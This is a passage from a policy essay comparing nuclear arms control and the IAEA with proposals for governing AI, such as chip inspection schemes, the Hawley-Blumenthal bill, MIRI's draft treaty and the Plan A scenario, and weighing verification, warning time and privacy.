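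People also disagree about how an AI disaster would happen. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that nuclear weapons were a known and quantifiable danger, while there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, similarly wrote that nobody had yet established credible ways for AI to destroy the world. He thinks states need to agree on what a threat is before they act together against it. AI has become far more capable since, but people who fear it still disagree about whether to worry most about engineered viruses, war or systems that escape human control.

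Röhrlich replies that it is "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support her, since the Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima and the NPT came 22 years after that, once both superpowers wanted it. So an AI agreement may not have to wait for a disaster. But Stewart is right that it needs governments to see a common threat, and Hiroshima at least removed any doubt about what nuclear weapons could do.

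### Could inspectors count chips?

Baker (2023) gives the most detailed defense of the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. After reviewing how governments check compliance with nuclear treaties, he expresses "qualified optimism" that doing the same for AI could become about as manageable, at least for training that uses thousands of specialized chips.

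In the system he sketches, every advanced chip has a unique identifier and a built-in mechanism for checking what it does, such as a log that reveals tampering. Countries report where their chips are. Inspectors choose identifiers at random, ask to see those chips and check that nobody has altered them. Chips, like fuel assemblies at a power reactor, are easy to count exactly.

Baker's formula for how many chips to check is

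n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

where p is the chance of catching a violation, M is the number of chips involved and N is the total number of declared chips. Suppose the world has declared 20 million AI chips, and a country has disabled the logs on the 33,000 it needs for the example run. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors need to check only about 1,400 chips. They would have to repeat this every 100 days, since the run takes that long, so they would check about 5,100 chips a year. Baker's rough estimate is that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year, besides 25,000 seals.

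Random checks can't find chips that nobody declared. To find those, Baker would watch chip factories for unreported production, track purchases of specialized equipment, use satellites and allow inspections of suspicious sites. He counts at least five layers of defense against hidden chips, most of them borrowed from nuclear practice.

The nuclear record partly supports this plan, but it also shows its weak point. Baker found no case in which a country tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the standard NPT safeguards. But Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret facilities that those safeguards missed. The IAEA relied mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies when it investigated hidden sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran. An AI agency would probably depend on the same intelligence services, and the countries they spy on would have reason to distrust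 it.

Baker's optimism also depends on engineers finding affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and on governments setting up a small inspection system early, with room to expand it. He concedes that nuclear inspectors have never had to check what software a machine was running. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that monitoring computations across borders would probably be unacceptably intrusive with the techniques then available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests a more modest standard, in which hardware shows that someone has tampered with it, much as an IAEA seal does. Baker's system could stop a dangerous model from being trained, but it could do nothing about weights that someone had already copied.

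In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She considered how technically difficult each version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discussed three of the tools in detail.

The IAEA has a database of public information that collects items such as news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. AI companies already publish documents about the abilities and risks of new models, and they could add records of misuse or outside audits. She gives the lowest rating to an inventory list,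 which would require a data center to report all its hardware.

Baker's plan depends on that inventory, because inspectors need a list of chips to sample from. The two tools that Krawec considers easier would do little to catch a government or company determined to cheat. Her reason for the low rating is political, though. Data center operators presumably know what they own, but no international body can make them report it.

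### Too little warning

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and one of Sastry's co-authors, supports an IAEA for AI. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, he argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the comparison between compute and nuclear material "is better than many people think." He contrasts the single TSMC and single ASML with the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. The contrast is odd because those countries are the result of proliferation, not the suppliers, but the figures on manufacturers of nuclear equipment support the same conclusion.

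Brundage also sees a limit that better monitoring wouldn't remove. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He expects similar gaps with AI. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centers but would have much more trouble with the top hundred or thousand. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature slowed research.

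The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other governments time to react. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he admits others could take months. If he is right about the fast ones, monthly inspections would be useless against them. He hopes capable and trustworthy AI auditors could watch continuously. Governments would then have to agree on whose AI to trust, which could be as hard to negotiate as the inspections.

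### Learning from a bad match

Hatz accepts many of these differences but thinks critics ask too much of the comparison. In the research she reviewed, people also use nuclear history to describe strategic problems, learn from plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Bohr and Oppenheimer's ideas for international control were radical, yet governments discussed them. These uses don't depend on chips behaving like uranium. Learning that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful.

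That is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but not of copying the IAEA, because copying an institution requires the two problems to be similar. It is also a little too permissive, since almost any comparison passes if both similarities and differences count in its favor. Aviation, biological research and medicine also have lessons for AI, and critics such as Klyman and Piliero would rather draw on those fields.

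Klyman and Piliero still keep one idea from nuclear weapons policy. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead, because it was in America's interest for Soviet weapons to be hard to steal or misuse. Klyman and Piliero think the United States and China could share AI safety technology for the same reason. Hatz cites research by Ding finding that this kind of sharing requires more trust when the technology is more complex, because each side risks giving away secrets along with the help. It is fairly easy to explain a lock without revealing how the warhead works, but it may be much harder to show a rival how to make an AI model safe without also showing them how to build a better one.

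## Do actual proposals for AI resemble reactor licensing or nonproliferation?

The strictest proposals look more like the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow than like the NPT, because the United States and China would have to limit themselves. The measures that American politicians have taken up so far are mostly weaker than reactor licensing. Several proposals combine the two nuclear systems by requiring something like a licence for some AI and banning the rest.

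### Testing without a licence

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to submit these models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could also ask for code, weights and training data. Refusing would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

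This sounds like the NRC, but the department could not reject a model for being dangerous. It would run tests and recommend to Congress each year how to oversee advanced AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money, and predicts that the demands for information would amount to regulation anyway. The senators chose the Energy Department, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, over the NRC, which licenses reactors.

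The bill went to a Senate committee, which had not acted on it by mid-2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. A later draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section with the same title as the testing programme, so the idea may survive.

The White House chose voluntary promises instead. Exactly a year after the bill appeared, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are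 due a month after that, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

Among nuclear institutions, the accord most resembles the inspection body that American utilities run themselves, but an AI company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no regulator like the NRC.

The government has also acted more forcefully without any formal licensing law. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes how in 2026 it temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable, fearing that hackers and terrorists would use it, and lifted the ban when the company promised extra safeguards. A company that has to satisfy officials before it can sell its product is in much the same position as a reactor builder, although a reactor builder can read the rules beforehand.

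### Eisenhower's bargain, with chips

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI named his 2024 proposal *Chips for Peace* after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace." Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate their own most powerful AI, share the benefits with other countries, and together stop outsiders from undercutting the rules, mainly by controlling chips.

This proposal resembles the existing nuclear order more closely than any of the others. National regulators would do the NRC's job, benefit sharing corresponds to Article IV of the NPT, and the chip controls correspond to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rules are aimed at the leading developers, so people who use ordinary AI products would notice little. Countries outside the group would lose most, and they could complain, as India has about the nuclear order, that the rules favor the countries that wrote them.

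No group of governments has adopted the framework. The United States restricts chip exports, but it has made no binding promise to regulate its own developers or share what they build, so other countries have seen only the part of the bargain that restricts them.

### A treaty that stops the race

The most detailed legal text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It contains 15 draft articles, which the United States and China would sign first. The agreement would make it illegal to use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Dozens of existing models exceed that limit, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

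A developer would need a permit to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It would have to disclose its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training, and a new international body could pause the work. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations without permission.

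The treaty would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, but a university laboratory might have to move its chips and use them remotely. People could keep using existing chatbots, but they would not get more capable general models, possibly for decades.

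Scher and colleagues modelled Article I of their proposed agreement on the NPT and cite the NRC's resident inspectors as a precedent for monitoring data centers. They also tried to close the loophole North Korea used when it left the NPT. To leave the new agreement, a country would have to give a year's notice, rather than the NPT's three months, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

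The draft is weakest at dealing with cheating by either of the two leaders, the United States and China. Short-notice inspections and findings that someone has broken the rules both need the consent of the treaty's governing council, which at first consists of those two countries. Either one could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is essentially the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. The other country could still spy and, as a last resort, would have a right to sabotage or bomb the offending data center. Signatories would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but it is hard to imagine either country keeping that promise.

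MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gentler start, in which the two governments promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and later warn each other of major training runs. The version of the treaty paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026 still says the political will does not exist.

### Plan A

The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A in *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike in the MIRI draft, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems as capable as the best human experts, and spend about ten years using them to work out how to make more capable systems safe.

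Both governments need to know where the chips are to trust each other. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they would trace existing chips through customer records and the size of data centers, which the planners think would find 98.5% of them. Factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them remotely.

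If the deal collapsed, each side could use these switches to destroy the other's new chips. As an alternative, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* suggests that the United States build data centers in Mongolia and China build them in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. It estimates that the monitoring hardware would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

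Each country would regulate its own companies. Other countries would join in return for data centers and a share of the wealth, much as the NPT offers reactors to countries that give up nuclear weapons. But the central bargain is between two rivals, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* reasonably calls it "an arms control deal."

The planners estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and remain quite uncertain. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that much of the monitoring technology does not exist yet, and that each government would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the original declarations.

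No government has adopted Plan A, and in its own scenario the plan remains politically unthinkable until 2028 or 2029.

| Proposal | What the rules cover | Who must show what | Who bears the cost | Nearest nuclear system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers submit models for testing | Developers; the Energy Department gets no new money | Reactor testing without the licence |
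| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | Companies satisfy auditors they hire | The companies | Utilities' self-inspection |
| Chips for Peace | Leading AI systems and chip exports | Developers satisfy their own government | Developers, and countries outside the group | The NRC plus the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| MIRI treaty | Training, chips and research | Developers satisfy American and Chinese inspectors | The two governments fund the inspectors; AI companies give up new products | Arms control for two countries, nonproliferation for the rest |
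| Plan A | Chips, data centers and training | Data centers prove what their chips are running | Data centers, and chip buyers through prices | Arms control with licensed sites |

### No IAEA yet

More than three years after OpenAI's founders and Guterres proposed an IAEA for AI, nobody has created one. In August 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI, but neither has inspectors.

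In an October 2026 interview for Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely. He thinks verification is practically impossible because advanced work is secret, AI has a huge number of users, and companies can build it into almost any product. The number of users matters less than he suggests, because Plan A and the MIRI treaty would have inspectors count chips and check large training runs. Secrecy is a stronger objection, particularly for military data centers.

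Neither plan would create a body like the IAEA. The IAEA answers to a board of many governments, and most of the countries it inspects have no veto over its findings. Plan A has no central regulator. The MIRI treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and either country could overrule it.

### Would chip rules watch everyone?

Alexander wrote his essay on chip rules for readers who had called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia. He compares the plan's chip rules to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which he knows well as a psychiatrist. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove they are secure, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can search. The system causes lost prescriptions, a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and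 most people hardly notice the rules.

He guesses that Plan A would move chip makers from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries. This is a rough guess. His first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. He also expects chips to cost a few percent more. Since the price of a given amount of compute falls by about 30% a year, a 5% rise would cancel about seven weeks of that fall.

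The comparison with medicines works well for factories and warehouses but is less reassuring about privacy, because the medicine database tracks individual patients. Alexander also mentions that the ban on cocaine, a stricter version of the same policy, led to no-knock raids and helped create the cartels.

Some people defend controls on AI chips by pointing to controls on uranium, but critics think that precedent is misleading. Inspectors can make sure a power station's uranium stays there without knowing anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips do the customers' work directly, such as translating a letter or designing a drug, so checking what the chips are doing may mean looking at what the customers are doing. These critics say no known technique can identify dangerous uses without intruding on other customers' privacy.

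Scher and colleagues have a partial answer. With 2025 methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. A data center with slow cables can serve customers but can't do large-scale training, so inspectors need only check the cables. This would avoid most of the intrusion, as long as a model is dangerous only while someone is training it. Once models can do AI research themselves, inspectors would have to watch what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive. So a government that waits longer for proof of danger would probably need more surveillance to control the danger.

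The effect on home computers depends on how fast they improve. An H100 costs around $40,000, so no ordinary laptop contains one, and the planners estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. But if production of consumer hardware were on track to double, they would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. One Astral Codex Ten reader worried less about losing a laptop than about owning one with a built-in lock. Alexander's assurance that nobody would need a licence for a laptop doesn't address that worry.

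Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies will give models away if training one costs $10 billion. To keep power from concentrating, the planners would make companies publish their research, so that anyone with enough compute could build a comparable model. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement. A defender of the plan in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* thinks the plan would still work without the ban, in which case the planners could drop one of their most unpopular ideas.

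Other critics worry most about who would control the off switch. A government that can halt every large data center has enormous power over its opponents, and these critics think this is a bad time to create that power because democracy is weakening in many countries. Alexander replies that without such a deal, a single company or a government allied with it may end up with even more power. Both fears are reasonable. Plan A shares control of the switch with a foreign rival, but this protects citizens from their own government only when the two governments disagree.

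Some of this control already exists. In January 2026, the Trump administration required chip makers to check their customers' identities and physical security as a condition of selling certain chips to China. Alexander points out that hardly anyone complained, but the rules apply only to exports, so the lack of complaint is weak evidence of how Americans would react to similar checks at home.

### A licensed tier and a forbidden tier

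MIRI's proposed treaty divides AI training into free, supervised and forbidden bands, much as governments divide uranium by enrichment level. The uranium division is less clear-cut, since the NPT forbids no level of enrichment and Iran's 3.67% limit came from a separate deal. The levels are still useful because inspectors can measure them at any time, and a country that starts enriching to higher levels gives others some warning.

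A compute threshold is also easy to measure, but it allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ in about four years. In a little over eight years, it would fall into the unsupervised band, since 16 chips could produce it in a week.

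*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, has since appeared. If the 60× estimate is right, the same result would fall below the prohibited threshold in about 14 months and become unsupervised in a little over two years. These figures assume that research continues at full speed, which is why the treaty also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

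Plan A's rule on publishing research does the opposite by favoring openness. This makes it harder for one company to gain a large lead, but every published improvement also lets people do more with chips that inspectors have missed. One critic of *AI 2040* wants to restrict publication instead. Kokotajlo told the critic he was open to a stricter version if there were political support, but he thinks limits on researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

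Companies will also design around any fixed number. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia made slower versions that stayed just inside the limits, and officials had to tighten the rules a year later. Drug makers similarly sold slightly altered versions of banned substances until Congress passed a law against them in 1986. The MIRI treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds in an emergency, but the looser limits return after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approve the change.

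A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The best substitute is probably to use compute to decide which projects need supervision, then test copies of the model during training. Such testing is a bit like sampling the gas in an enrichment plant. But a finished model can improve when people find better ways to prompt it, whereas uranium enriched to 5% stays at 5% whatever engineers learn about it.

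The biggest difference is the warning time. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed for a year of warning. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 chips would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, so small-scale cheating would be slow. But their proposed treaty lets large data centers keep running existing models. At the same speed per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips could reach that limit in about three hours and 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

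Slow cables would lengthen the warning time, because a government would have to rewire the building first. Remote switches could stop the training within minutes. Without either, an AI threshold might catch a company cheating secretly but would do little to stop a government that decided to break the treaty openly.
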